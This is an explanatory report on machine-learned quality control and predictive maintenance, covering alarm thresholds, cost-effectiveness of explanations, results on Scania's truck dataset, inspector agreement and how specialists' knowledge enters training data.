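# Human expertise and explainable decisions in machine-learned quality control and maintenance

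## What the systems do and why managers and specialists disagree about them

Quality control and predictive maintenance are two industrial uses of machine learning, which fits a decision rule to past examples instead of having someone write it by hand. A quality-control system examines products and picks out the defective ones. A predictive-maintenance system monitors equipment and warns when the data suggest that a part will soon fail, so that a crew can service it before it breaks instead of on a fixed schedule. Factories, power plants and transport operators use both. Inspectors, maintenance technicians, reliability engineers and process engineers used to make these decisions. This report calls them all specialists, meaning people whose trade knowledge the decision draws on.

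Managers and specialists often judge the same system differently, and much of their disagreement comes from how the system turns raw data into an action.

### From a photograph to a rejected board

In a hypothetical but typical factory that makes 10,000 circuit boards a day, a camera above the line photographs each board after soldering. Software aligns the photograph with the board's design and cuts it into small images, one for each solder joint. A neural network trained on images that inspectors had labelled good or defective gives each joint a score between 0 and 1. A high score means that the joint resembles the defective ones. The board's score is the highest score among its joints.

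An engineer sets a threshold for the score, say 0.5, and the line diverts every board that scores higher. In *AI in manufacturing*, the OECD lists this kind of automated visual inspection among the most established uses of AI in quality control, and gives the example of checking circuit boards for soldering defects and missing components.

The system can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a sound part rejected, and a miss is a defective part passed. Suppose that 100 of the day's 10,000 boards are really defective. Two possible thresholds might then give these results:

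| Threshold | Boards rejected | Really defective | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 290 | 90 | 200 | 10 | 31% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 30 | 70% | 70% |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, which is 90 out of 290 at the lower threshold. Recall is the share of real defects that the system flags, which is 90 out of 100. Engineers also call recall for defects the detection rate. A higher threshold flags fewer sound boards but misses more defective ones. The network alone can't determine which threshold is better, because that depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

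Accuracy is a poor measure of performance when defects are rare. At a threshold of 0.5, the system classifies 97.9% of the boards correctly, but a system that passed every board would classify 99% correctly.

A factory can also set two thresholds and have an inspector decide on boards that score between them. This range of uncertain scores is called the referral band.

### From a vibration to a work order

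The other running example is a vibration monitor on a pump in a power plant. A sensor on the bearing housing records the movement of the metal many thousand times a second. Software breaks the recording down into its frequencies, because a damaged bearing knocks at a predictable rate. Where the balls press squarely on the rings and the outer ring stands still, a crack in the outer ring produces

f = (n / 2) × r × (1 − d / D)

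knocks a second, where n is the number of balls, r the shaft's revolutions per second, d the diameter of a ball and D the diameter of the circle on which the balls' centres run. With nine balls, 25 revolutions a second and a d/D of 0.2, that makes 90.

The monitor compares each new recording with the pump's own history, or with a fleet of similar pumps, and produces an anomaly score, which measures how unusual the recording is. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes an anomaly, which is any significant departure from the normal state, from a fault, which is a departure beyond what is acceptable, and from a failure, in which a fault permanently disrupts the system's function. A pump that carries a heavier load than usual may therefore show an anomaly without having a fault.

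Many monitors also estimate remaining useful life, the running time left before the component fails. The simplest method assumes steady growth. If vibration is 4 millimetres per second, grows by 0.5 a week and must not exceed 7, the component has (7 − 4) / 0.5 = 6 weeks left. Real wear seldom follows a straight line, so engineers train models on the sensor histories of components that have already failed. The OECD names the shortage of such labelled failure data as a main difficulty, especially for reliable equipment, and adds that a model trained on one type of machine may do badly on another.

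Here too, a threshold turns the number into an action. When the estimate falls below, say, four weeks, the monitor creates a work order, and a planner finds a crew, a new bearing and an hour when the pump can be stopped. In maintenance, a false alarm occurs when the monitor flags healthy equipment as failing, and the crew opens the pump and finds nothing wrong. A miss occurs when the monitor doesn't flag a coming failure, and the bearing seizes during a night shift.

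Either task can run on a transparent model, whose rule a person can read, or an opaque one, which is too complex for a person to follow from input to output. A rule such as "Raise an alarm when the knock at 90 a second is three times as strong as when the bearing was new" is transparent, while the camera's neural network, which may have millions of internal numbers, is opaque. Developers often use a separate method to produce an after-the-fact explanation of an opaque model's output. Cummins, Sommers and colleagues (2024) surveyed 102 studies in *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, which has the same main title as Pashami's paper. They found that work on remaining useful life tends to use after-the-fact explanations, while work on diagnosing faults tends to use transparent models.

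### What each side wants

Managers want less inspection labour, scrap, downtime and unnecessary servicing. Fixed schedules waste good parts, because a crew that changes every bearing after 12 months throws away many that would have run for 20. Saving labour matters more where staff are hard to find. The OECD describes an egg-processing company, Moba, that used to check eggs for cracks by tapping them and now uses video analysis. Its vision system also estimates weight without scales, which avoids much of the calibration and cleaning that had taken four workers hours each day. This is the company's account of its own product, but the aim is typical.

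Managers also have a fair point that human inspectors miss defects and judge inconsistently. Two inspectors can disagree about the same solder joint, and one inspector can judge it differently a week later. A camera system with a fixed threshold at least gives identical images the same verdict. To managers, a right to overrule the system looks like bringing back the inconsistency that the factory paid to remove.

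Specialists argue first from responsibility. An inspector who signs the release of a batch, or a technician who signs that a pump is fit to run, is accountable for the result. If a board later fails inside a customer's machine, a score of 0.3 does little to justify the decision to release it.

Specialists also know things that are missing from the data. The technician knows that a contractor was hammering on the next pipe when the vibration peaked, and the inspector knows that this week's flux leaves a shiny, harmless residue. Pashami and colleagues note that decisions about wind turbine repairs depend not only on the alarm but also on spare parts, transport to the site, available staff and whether the weather allows a crew to climb the tower. They argue that nobody can formalise the full context well enough to automate the reasoning, and that a system's value depends much more on how operators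 respond to its alerts than on how accurate the alerts are.

Specialists also have to deal with false alarms every day. At a precision of 31%, more than two in three of the flagged boards an inspector checks are sound. The OECD reports that false alarms erode users' trust in maintenance systems. It describes a different problem in visual inspection, where operators hesitate over whether to act when the system flags a defect they cannot easily see.

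Some staff resist these systems because they fear losing their jobs. ING, a Dutch bank that researches manufacturing, reports that this fear is common, but it expects labor shortages to make large layoffs in the sector unlikely. Managers who attribute every objection to this fear will dismiss the technical objections too.

A good part of the disagreement arises because managers and specialists judge the system at different scales. A manager looks at a month's output, over which a system with better recall than the inspectors is an improvement even if it makes some absurd mistakes. A specialist has to judge one board, and she can't tell from the monthly average whether that board is sound. Both can be right, but the average becomes a problem when it is used as a reason to stop examining individual boards. Specialists then become prone to overreliance, which means following the system when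 it is wrong. For example, an inspector sees a cracked joint but passes the board because the system gave it a defect score of 0.1.

### Being told why, checking and overruling

Specialists who complain that a system is a "black box" may want any of three things. They may want an explanation of its output. They may want to check its decision against independent evidence, such as a measurement or a strip-down of the machine. Or they may want to overrule the decision, which requires the authority, time and physical means to do so.

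A buyer who looked only at the inspector's screen could call a system explainable even if the inspector could neither check nor overrule its decision. Suppose the camera system rejects a board and shows her a heatmap, an overlay marking the parts of the image that most influenced the score. A red patch over one chip gives her a partial reason for the rejection. But she cannot check the suspect joints, because they lie under the chip, where a magnifier cannot reach, and the factory has no X-ray machine. She also cannot overrule the decision, because the line has already dropped the board into a crusher.

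The pump can be the reverse case, where the technician can check and overrule a model that gives no reasons. The model estimates that one bearing has three weeks left. She holds a portable meter against the housing to check for the knock that repeats 90 times a second, and takes a grease sample to look for metal particles. If she finds neither, she postpones the work order, as the plant's rules allow.

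The right to overrule the system can also be of little use on its own. An operator who has a release button but only three seconds for each board, and nothing to go on except the score, has no grounds for overruling the system.

Explanation software can supply reasons for a model's decision, but checking the decision may require an instrument or an extra hour at the bench, and overruling it depends on job rules and on where the scrap chute is. Reasons can make checking quicker, since a heatmap or a named frequency shows the specialist where to measure. They do not replace checking, because an explanation can sound plausible without being faithful, that is, without describing what the model relied on. Whether explanations reduce or increase overreliance is an empirical question.

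### How widely industry uses them

Few statistics isolate the use of AI for quality control and maintenance, and the figures for AI in manufacturing overstate how common these uses are. ING, citing Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reports that 17% of EU manufacturers used at least one AI technology in 2025, compared with 20% of firms across all sectors. *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, published on the EU's open-data portal, data.europa.eu, puts electricity and other utilities at 34% for the same year and lists transport and storage among the sectors generally below 12%. All of these figures include firms that use AI only for other purposes, such as generating text in the sales office.

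The most recent breakdown by purpose is from 2024. The OECD reports that 10.6% of EU manufacturers with at least ten employees used AI that year, but only 2.8% used it in production processes, a category that includes predictive maintenance, quality control, drones and robots. Only 2.7% used image recognition for any purpose. Among electronics firms, the most likely to own a camera that scores circuit boards, 6.0% used AI in production. In 2025, 17% of manufacturers used AI. If the share of these using it in production was the same as in 2024, between 4% and 5% of all manufacturers did so. That estimate may be too high, because text and media tools lead the recent uses of AI across the economy.

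An independent survey of around 1,600 manufacturers, run every three years by the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI, gives a much higher figure. According to the institute's report, *Artificial Intelligence in Production*, about 16% of firms used AI in their production processes. The share was about 30% among firms with 500 or more employees and one in three among vehicle makers. The gap between these results and the EU's 2.8% probably comes more from how each survey defines AI and draws its sample than from any German lead. Most of the German firms that used AI had it in only one area of production. Heimberger (2026), whose dissertation draws on the same survey, describes the use of AI in production as cautious.

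American figures are newer and less specific. The U.S. Census Bureau, in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), found that 19.8% of firms were using AI in some business function in the survey period that ended on 3 May 2026. In November 2025 the bureau had broadened its question from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function, so the figure is not directly comparable with earlier ones. Manufacturing is in the lower half of sectors for AI use, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), found that firms using AI most often applied it to sales and marketing, strategy and IT. Of these firms, 66% used it only to assist people in their tasks, and AI reduced employment in 2% of firms. Those results cover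 the whole economy, so they are weak evidence about inspection benches.

### How little the research has to do with users

Research on explaining such systems has grown quickly, but most of it has not involved the people who would read the explanations. In *Human-in-the-Loop XAI for Predictive Maintenance*, Risqi, Tjahjono and Palade (2025) reviewed the research most likely to involve them. XAI means explainable AI, and "human in the loop" means that a person takes part in the system's work. The review covers 63 journal articles on manufacturing, energy and transport, found in three databases and published between 2019 and early 2025. Risqi and colleagues conclude that designers must fit these systems to the workflow and cognitive needs of maintenance staff as well as making the models perform. A plant cannot use this advice to estimate how much better its technicians' decisions would be.

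The survey by Cummins and colleagues shows that a study of explanation methods can be done without users. To be included, a paper had to apply an explanation method to a maintenance case and show the result, but nobody had to have read that result. Bearing data was the most common kind, used in 17 of the 102 studies. The most popular method by far was SHAP, a form of feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to the output. A researcher can run SHAP on a published bearing data set without involving a technician. Cummins and colleagues write that the people affected by these systems have had "considerably less attention" than the models.

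Pashami and colleagues found no consensus among researchers or practitioners on which explanations matter in maintenance. According to ITEA, a European programme for industrial software research, the EXPLAIN project built prototypes for tasks including vibration monitoring and visual inspection, and evaluated them through interviews, surveys and real-world tests. Interviews and surveys can show that operators find an explanation useful. Testing whether it helps them catch more wrong decisions requires giving them cases with known answers, including some the system gets wrong, and counting the errors they catch with and without it.

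## Working out what automation saves and what an explanation is worth

Whether a monitoring system saves money depends on what the plant does after an alarm. A correct alarm lets the plant replace a breakdown with a cheaper planned repair, while a false alarm sends a crew to equipment that needs no work. *Cost-Efficiency and Cost-Effectiveness of XAI in Predictive Maintenance* (Hughes, Perinpanayagam and Ball, 2025) compares the savings from correct alarms with the cost of false ones to find out when acting on alarms pays. It then calculates how much an explanation would have to save to justify choosing a less accurate model.

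### When acting on alarms pays

Let f be the cost of an unexpected failure and m the cost of the preventive work that would have avoided it. TP (true positives) is the number of correct alarms and FP (false positives) the number of false ones. Each correct alarm saves f − m, because the plant pays for the planned repair instead of the breakdown. Each false alarm wastes m. Acting on the alarms therefore pays if

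TP × (f − m) > FP × m

Moving the terms with m to one side gives TP × f > (TP + FP) × m, which is the same as

m/f < TP / (TP + FP)

The right-hand side is the system's precision. If a planned bearing change costs $1,000 and a seized pump costs $10,000, m/f is 0.1, so more than one alarm in ten has to be correct.

This is a strict test, because it charges the plant for a full repair after every alarm. Most crews look before they dismantle anything. If an inspection costs a fraction λ of the repair, a false alarm wastes only λm, and the condition becomes

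m/f < TP / (TP + λFP)

Hughes and colleagues use the strict version for most of their analysis because they don't want to guess how a plant organises its inspections. The choice makes a large difference, though. Take an invented plant with 1,000 machines, of which 10 are about to fail. Its monitor has a recall of 0.9, so it flags 9 of the 10, and it also flags 50 healthy machines. Its precision is 9/59, or about 15%. If crews repair every flagged machine, the monitor saves money only where m/f is below 0.15. If they inspect first and λ is 0.1, the limit rises to 9/(9 + 5), or 0.64. A plant where a planned repair costs a third as much as a breakdown would lose money the first way and save it the second, with the same model. (Charging for inspections of the nine failing machines as well would lower the limit only slightly, to 0.60.)

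A system can pass this test and still have the wrong threshold. On the circuit-board line, let m be the cost of scrapping a board and f the cost of shipping a defective one. At a threshold of 0.5 the precision is 31%, so rejecting boards pays whenever m/f is below 0.31. But lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 rejects another 190 boards, of which only 20 (10.5%) are defective. If m/f is 0.2, the lower threshold still saves money, but the higher one saves more. To find the best threshold, an engineer has to compare m/f with the precision of the extra alarms at each step down.

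### Why rare failures make most alarms false

The monitor in the example flags 90% of the failing machines and only about 5% of the healthy ones. Yet 85% of its alarms are false, because the plant has 99 healthy machines for every failing one, so the healthy machines it flags outnumber the failing ones it flags.

If p is the share of machines about to fail, r the recall and a the share of healthy machines that the monitor flags, then

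precision = r × p / (r × p + a × (1 − p))

With r and a held at the values in the example, precision changes with p as follows:

| Share of machines about to fail | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% |

This monitor will have a precision of 15% in the plant, but a supplier who tests it on data in which half the machines are failing can honestly report 95%. A buyer should therefore ask what share of the test cases were failures, and recalculate precision for the plant's failure rate before using the break-even rule. Hughes and colleagues similarly warn that cost estimates mislead when failures are more or less common in the test data than in real use.

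Improving the model is hard at these rates, and making the inspection cheaper is often easier. For half of the alarms to be correct when 1% of machines are failing, the monitor would have to flag only 9 of the 990 healthy machines instead of 50, without losing any recall.

### Putting a price on an explanation

To compare models, Hughes and colleagues divide what a model saves by what a perfect predictor would save. They call the result the cost-effectiveness ratio. A perfect predictor flags every failing machine and no healthy one, so with FN (false negatives) as the number of misses, it saves (TP + FN) × (f − m). The ratio is

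[TP × (f − m) − FP × m] / [(TP + FN) × (f − m)]

Dividing top and bottom by f − m turns this into

recall − FR × (m/f) / (1 − m/f)

where FR is the number of false alarms per actual failure. In the example FR is 5, and at an m/f of 0.1 the ratio is 0.9 − 5 × 0.1/0.9, or 0.34. With f at $10,000 and m at $1,000, a perfect predictor would save $90,000 and the monitor saves $31,000.

The value of an explanation comes in through a factor α, which is the cost of maintenance guided by the explanation divided by its cost without one. If knowing which bearing to open makes the average job 30% cheaper, α is 0.7. Replacing m with αm in the model's savings, but not in the perfect predictor's, gives

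[recall − α × (m/f) × (recall + FR)] / (1 − m/f)

At α = 0.7, the ratio in the example rises from 0.34 to 0.54. The ratio can exceed 1, because an explained model with cheap enough repairs can save more than a perfect predictor without explanations.

In the example the explanation is worth $17,700. But $15,000 of that comes from the 50 false alarms, where it only makes unnecessary work cheaper. A plant that inspects before repairing has already avoided most of this waste. Hughes and colleagues also give a version of the ratio with λ in it, in which FR becomes λFR. With λ at 0.1, the savings compare like this:

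| What crews do after an alarm | Savings without explanation | Savings with α = 0.7 | Value of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair every flagged machine | $31,000 | $48,700 | $17,700 |
| Inspect first, repair if needed | $76,000 | $80,200 | $4,200 |

Inspecting first saves an extra $45,000 without any explanation. A manager who can afford only one should probably buy the vibration meter and the technician's hour rather than the explanation software. An explanation that shows the technician where to put the meter can still shorten the inspection, but the second row already includes that benefit, since α lowers the cost of inspections there too.

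### What transparency costs in accuracy

Engineers often describe the choice of model as a trade-off between a transparent model that is easier to understand and an opaque one that predicts better. Hughes and colleagues ask how much the transparent model's explanations would have to reduce maintenance costs to cover the cost of its extra errors.

They tried this on published results for faults in a car engine. For one fault, a neural network found every case and made three false predictions, for a precision of 0.9986. A linear regression, which is transparent, had a precision of 0.647. They calculate that the linear model would break even over the same range of costs as the network if its explanations cut maintenance costs by 35.3%. Whether they would is untested, because no mechanic used the linear model's output to repair an engine. Both precision figures would also be lower in service,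 because three errors at a precision of 0.9986 imply more than 2,000 correct detections, far more cases of one fault than most workshops ever see.

Their other comparison is a simulation of 300 components. For each one, they generated a remaining useful life and two predictions of it, one with small random errors to represent an opaque model and one with larger errors to represent a transparent model. They counted a component as failing if it had 14 days or less of useful life left, since a planner who orders parts and books crews two weeks ahead only needs to know whether it will last that long. With m/f at 0.5, the transparent model matched the opaque one if explanations cut maintenance costs by 37%. If they cut costs by 54%, it did better than a perfect predictor without explanations.

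Once m/f fell below 0.22, however, no explanation could close the gap. An explanation can at most reduce the maintenance bill to zero. When repairs are cheap and failures are expensive, the maintenance bill is small to begin with, and the failures that the weaker model misses cost more than the whole of it. The exact limit depends on the two models. Setting α to zero for the transparent model and equating the two ratios puts it at

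(recall of opaque model − recall of transparent model) / (recall of opaque model + its FR)

Suppose a rival to the monitor in the example catches all 10 failures with only 20 false alarms. The limit is then 0.1/3, or about 0.03. If a breakdown costs $10,000 and a planned repair costs less than about $330, the rival saves more even if the transparent model's repairs are free. A transparent model also has an upper limit on m/f, above which its false alarms cost more than it saves. Hughes and colleagues put this limit at precision divided by α.

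Dhande, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance*, priced the trade-off in dollars for 10,000 simulated CNC machines, which are computer-controlled machine tools. They assumed $25,000 for a missed failure, $5,000 for a planned repair and $500 for a false alarm, so m/f is 0.2 and λ is 0.1. The test set had 2,000 machines and 66 failures, and the results are averages over five ways of splitting the data:

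| Model | Failures caught | False alarms | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 51 | 333 | 51.7% |
| Decision tree | 59 | 229 | 65.0% |
| Causal model | 59 | 193 | 66.4% |
| Random forest | 64 | 207 | 70.8% |

The logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted inputs, had a precision of 13%. It would fail the strict test at an m/f of 0.2, but it halved the cost because a false alarm costs only a tenth of a repair. The random forest is hard to follow because it averages many decision trees, but it saved $95,400 more than the single tree. The tree's repairs and false alarms together cost about $411,000, so the tree would match the forest only if being able to read its reasons made that work about 23% cheaper. The causal model, in which the engineers wrote down how each type of failure comes about, would need a reduction of about 19%.

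Those targets don't look impossible. In one test split the causal model identified the right cause for all 62 failures from heat, power or overstrain, and a crew that knows the cause can bring the right part. It did much worse on tool wear, where it detected three of seven failures and identified the cause of one. The comparison calls for caution because Dhande and colleagues work for Causify AI, a company with an interest in causal models, and because the simulated failures mostly follow simple threshold rules. That favours models built on such rules, though the random forest still performed better.

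Tuning a model to minimise cost on its training data may not increase its savings on new data. In the benchmark, when Dhande and colleagues chose the logistic regression's threshold this way, its savings on the test data fell slightly, from 51.7% to 50.7%.

### What the formula leaves out

The weakest part of the cost-effectiveness ratio is α. Hughes and colleagues assume values for it, and a plant that does the same can justify almost any system. The plant could instead measure α by recording the crew hours and parts used on similar jobs with and without the explanation.

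Using a single α for all alarms also tends to overstate what an explanation is worth. An explanation may lead the technician straight to the damaged part when the alarm is correct, but after a false alarm it points to a part that is fine, and she may spend longer looking for damage because the explanation led her to expect it. If crews repair every flagged machine, and the explanation makes work 30% cheaper after correct alarms but 20% more expensive after false ones, it reduces the monitor's savings from $31,000 to $23,700.

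The formula also leaves out alarms that technicians ignore. If they ignore alarms at random, savings fall by the share ignored. In the plant that inspects first, ignoring 40% of alarms reduces savings from $76,000 to $45,600. If an explanation convinced technicians to ignore only 10%, savings would rise to $68,400, and the explanation would be worth $22,800 even if it made no repair cheaper. That is more than five times the $4,200 it was worth by making work cheaper. On these numbers, explanations would save the most money by getting technicians to act on more correct alarms, but only experiments can show whether they have that effect.

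Experienced technicians, however, tend to dismiss false alarms more often than correct ones. Suppose those at the plant that repairs every flagged machine instead dismiss 30 of the 50 false alarms and, by mistake, one of the nine correct ones. Savings rise from $31,000 to $52,000, because each dismissed false alarm saves $1,000 and the mistake costs $9,000. An explanation that persuaded them to act on all 59 alarms again would cost the plant $21,000, although a manager who measures success by the share of alarms acted on would record an improvement.

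The calculation also omits specialists' time. If a technician earning $80 an hour spends half an hour on the explanation for each of the 59 alarms, the labor costs $2,360, more than half of the $4,200. Hughes and colleagues say that a large investment needs a calculation over the system's whole life, which would include sensors, software and retraining.

f also leaves out harm to people, which needs different treatment. A plant could add the expected compensation for an injury to f, but it would then be trading injuries against cheaper bearing changes. It is better to first set a limit on how many dangerous failures the system may miss, then compare costs only among the models that meet it.

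### What happened when researchers minimised cost for a fleet of trucks

Scania, a Swedish truck maker, has released data that come closer than invented examples to showing how a cost rule behaves on real equipment. *SCANIA Component X dataset* (Kharazian, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) describes sensor readings and repair records for one engine part, which the company doesn't name. A model has to sort each truck into one of five classes. Class 0 means the part is more than 48 time steps from failure, and class 4 means it will fail within six. In the test set, 4,903 of the 5,045 trucks belong to class 0 and 60 to class 4.

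Company experts set the costs. Calling a healthy truck faulty costs 7 to 10 units, representing an unnecessary workshop check. Calling a faulty truck healthy costs 200 to 500 units, with the highest cost for a truck in class 4. A correct prediction costs nothing. Scania altered the repair rates to protect confidential information, so the results don't show how often its trucks actually fail.

In *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X*, Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2025) trained models made of many small decision trees on only the latest reading from each truck. They chose the model with the lowest cost on a separate validation set. Its cost on the test set was 37,733 units, compared with 39,123 for the best earlier result they list.

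The results in their test table are less flattering. The model put 2,928 of the 4,903 healthy trucks (60%) in class 4, along with 51 of the 60 most urgent trucks, a recall of 85%. A mechanic would have to check about 60 of the 3,052 trucks in class 4 to find one that was about to fail. Another 73 of the 3,052 belonged to the less urgent failure classes. Even counting those, only 4% of the trucks in class 4 had a failure coming within 48 time steps.

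The model wasn't malfunctioning. A false alarm in class 4 costs 10 units and a complete miss costs 500, so sending a truck to the workshop lowers the expected cost once its chance of imminent failure is above 10/510, or about 2%. A model that minimises cost under these rules will flag many healthy trucks.

Carpentier, De Temmerman and Verbeke (2024), in *Towards Contextual, Cost-Efficient Predictive Maintenance in Heavy-Duty Trucks*, had already run into this. They entered the competition for which Scania released the data, and found that putting every truck in class 4 beat all their models on cost. Their best model ended up doing exactly that. The test costs of the simple strategies can be calculated from the cost table:

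| Strategy | Cost on the test set |
|---|---|
| Put every truck in class 0 | 56,100 |
| Put every truck in class 4 | 49,671 |
| Model by Dimidov and colleagues | 37,733 |

The model is therefore 24% cheaper than checking the whole fleet. But Dimidov and colleagues admit that so many false alarms turn predictive maintenance into a kind of preventive maintenance, and that the competition's organisers never said how much a fleet manager would have to save before switching from one to the other.

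Workshops have limited capacity, but the cost table assigns the same 10 units to the first unnecessary check in class 4 and to the 2,928th, as if mechanics and bays were unlimited. If the workshops can take only 500 extra trucks before the urgent ones fail, and they pick from class 4 at random, they will find about 8 of the 51 urgent ones. Ranking the trucks by the model's estimated probability might improve on this, but the planner can't tell from a class label alone which trucks to check first.

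The saving also depends heavily on the price of a check. False alarms on healthy trucks make up 82% of the model's total cost. If each unnecessary check cost about 60% more than the experts assumed, for example because the truck missed a delivery, using this model would cost more than putting every truck in class 0. Retraining it with the new prices would help, but someone would first have to notice that the old ones were wrong.

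Other results on the same data show how easily the answer changes. *Cost-Optimised Machine Learning Model Comparison for Predictive Maintenance* (Yang and Iqbal, 2025) used the same cost table but a different test set, on which flagging no truck was cheaper than flagging all of them. That test set must therefore have contained fewer failing trucks, or less urgent ones. Only two of the paper's models cost less than flagging none. One was a random forest that was right 97% of the time but correctly classified just two cases from the failure classes. Its average cost per truck was 8.59 units, against 8.62 for flagging none.

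In January 2026, Kim and Kim reported a test cost of 36,314 units in *Two-Stage LightGBM Framework for Cost-Sensitive Prediction of Impending Failures of Component X*, lower than that of Dimidov and colleagues. But their system caught 77% of the most urgent trucks, compared with 85% for Dimidov and colleagues' system. A fleet manager who looked only at total cost would choose the system that catches fewer of the trucks about to break down.

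Dimidov and colleagues also used SHAP, a feature-attribution method, to explain their model. The most influential input was how long the truck had been using the part. Other inputs had names such as "397_31" because Scania had hidden what the sensors measure. Scania's engineers could replace the codes with real names. But a mechanic with 60 trucks to check for each urgent one would learn little from the published form about where to look, and there is no reason to expect α to be much below 1.

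## Putting specialists' knowledge into the data and the model

Specialists can put their knowledge into a system well before it is in use. Inspectors and engineers decide what counts as a defect or a failure, label examples, clean maintenance records, choose measurements that have a physical meaning, and write down the known ways a part can fail. A mistake in any of these steps is hard to notice later, because developers usually test a model on data prepared the same way as its training data.

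### Deciding what counts as a defect

Every solder joint has slightly more or less solder than the design specifies, so someone has to set the minimum acceptable amount. Written standards seldom settle every case. *How and Why We Need to Capture Tacit Knowledge in Manufacturing* (Johnson, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) describes two UK case studies of inspectors checking aerospace components. The inspectors relied most on tacit knowledge (know-how gained through practice and rarely put into words) where the standard was vague or the task left more to interpretation. The paper also cites earlier research in which unclear standards led inspectors to develop their own criteria, which can drift over time. If inspectors label three years of training data this way, a network trained on it learns a mixture of all their criteria.

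Criteria also change for good reasons. One customer may accept a scratch on the inside of a housing that another rejects. *Acceptance Sampling with Multiple Inspectors* (Franceschini, Maisano and Mastrogiacomo, 2025) describes a small Italian maker of luxury garments whose products change so often that its inspectors struggle to keep to a common standard. A factory can limit this problem by recording what the inspector saw separately from the verdict. If a label reads "scratch, 4 mm, inner face" instead of only "defective", an engineer can work out the new verdict when a customer changes the limit, without anyone having to look at the part again.

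The word "failure" is equally ambiguous in maintenance. A pump might count as failed when it seizes, when its vibration passes 7 millimetres per second, or when a technician decides to replace the bearing. A model trained on the last definition predicts what technicians do, including their overcautious decisions.

### Measuring how far inspectors agree

Before using inspectors' labels, a factory can give two inspectors the same parts and compare their verdicts. Trindade (2022), in *Attribute Gauge Analysis*, gives an example with 100 parts. The inspectors agreed on 42 parts in one category and 44 in the other, and disagreed on 14. If the 42 are the parts that both passed, the verdicts look like this:

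| | Second inspector passes | Second inspector rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First inspector passes | 42 | 9 | 51 |
| First inspector rejects | 5 | 44 | 49 |
| Total | 47 | 53 | 100 |

They agree on 86% of the parts, but two people who guessed would also agree on some. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the inspectors would agree if each passed as many parts as before but picked them at random. The probability that both would pass a part is 0.51 × 0.47, or about 0.24, and the probability that both would reject it is 0.49 × 0.53, or about 0.26. Their sum is 0.4994, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.4994) / (1 − 0.4994), or 0.72. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

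Inspectors can agree often and still have a low kappa. Quality Magazine gives an example in which they agree 74.3% of the time but kappa is only 0.356, which it calls unacceptable in most settings. It suggests remedies such as clearer acceptance standards, better lighting, training, and boundary samples, which are real parts kept on the bench to show the acceptance limit.

The gap between percentage agreement and kappa widens when defects are rare. Suppose two inspectors check 100 circuit boards. Both pass 92, both reject two, and each rejects three that the other passes. They agree on 94% of the boards, but chance agreement is about 90%, so kappa is only 0.37. Their overall agreement looks excellent because most boards are easy to judge, but they agree on only two of the eight boards that at least one of them rejects. A report that gives the four counts as well as kappa lets the reader see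 this.

Kappa also doesn't measure whether the inspectors are right, since both may miss the same cracks. *Assessment of Aircraft Engine Blade Inspection Performance Using Attribute Agreement Analysis* (2022) therefore examined inspectors' accuracy as well as their consistency and reproducibility. Johnson and colleagues cite typical error rates of 20% to 30% for visual inspection, but that figure comes from research published in 1975.

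Errors in the labels can make a system look worse or better than it is. Suppose the inspectors who label the circuit boards pass 20 of the 100 defective ones. If the network still flags 90 of the 100, including 18 of those 20, these 18 correct alarms count as false, and measured precision at the lower threshold falls from 31% to 25%. A network that has learned to pass the same 20 boards as the inspectors is more dangerous. If it flags 72 of the other 80, its measured recall is 90%, but its real recall is 72%.

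When several inspectors label each part, the factory has to choose how to combine their verdicts. Franceschini and colleagues show that reasonable methods can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a factory accepts a batch if a sample contains at most one defective item, and each of three inspectors rejects a different item. Under majority vote, no item counts as defective and the batch passes, but if a single rejection is enough, three items count as defective and the batch fails. Developers who merge training labels by majority vote make the same kind of choice, often without asking anyone in quality control. It is safer to keep every verdict and settle disagreements with a measurement, such as an X-ray of the joint.

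### Repairing the records and choosing the measurements

Labels for maintenance models often come from old work orders. A typical order might read "Replaced bearing, pump running." It records the repair but not whether the bearing had cracked, the crew changed it as a precaution, or a misaligned shaft had been wearing out one bearing after another. If crews change bearings every 12 months, a model that treats replacements as failures can learn to predict failure at 12 months.

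A technician who reviews old work orders can separate breakdowns from preventive work and correct the failure dates, since crews often close an order days after the failure. She can also mark parts that were still in good condition when removed. These records are useful because a bearing that was still good after 12 months would have lasted longer than that, though we don't know how much longer.

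Specialists can also choose measurements that keep their meaning when conditions change. The cracked bearing in the power-plant pump knocks 90 times a second when the shaft turns 25 times a second. If the shaft slows to 20 turns a second, the bearing knocks 72 times a second, and a monitor set to detect only 90 knocks a second will miss it. Dividing by the shaft speed gives 3.6 knocks per turn in both cases. An engineer who knows how bearings work can add this ratio to the data, whereas a network would need recordings of damaged bearings at many speeds to learn it.

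### Writing down how things fail

Many plants already have a document that sets out how their equipment fails. Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, is a table in which engineers list how each part can fail, with what signs and what consequences. For a pump, part of it might look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Signs | Consequence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing | Crack in outer ring | 3.6 knocks per revolution, metal in grease | Shaft seizes | Replace bearing |
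| Suction strainer | Blockage | Low pressure at the inlet | Cavitation (vapour bubbles that damage the pump) | Clean strainer |
| Seal | Wear | Leak at the shaft | Loss of fluid | Replace seal |

Engineers usually also score how severe each failure is and how often it occurs.

To make the table usable by software, developers can turn each row into rules, such as "If inlet pressure is low and vibration is high, suspect a blocked strainer," or into part of a knowledge graph, a network of items joined by named links. The first row becomes links such as "crack in outer ring – affects – bearing" and "crack in outer ring – indicated by – metal in grease". A graph makes it easy to follow a chain across rows. For example, if engineers add a link showing that cavitation speeds up seal wear, a technician who has replaced the same seal three times can trace the problem back to the strainer.

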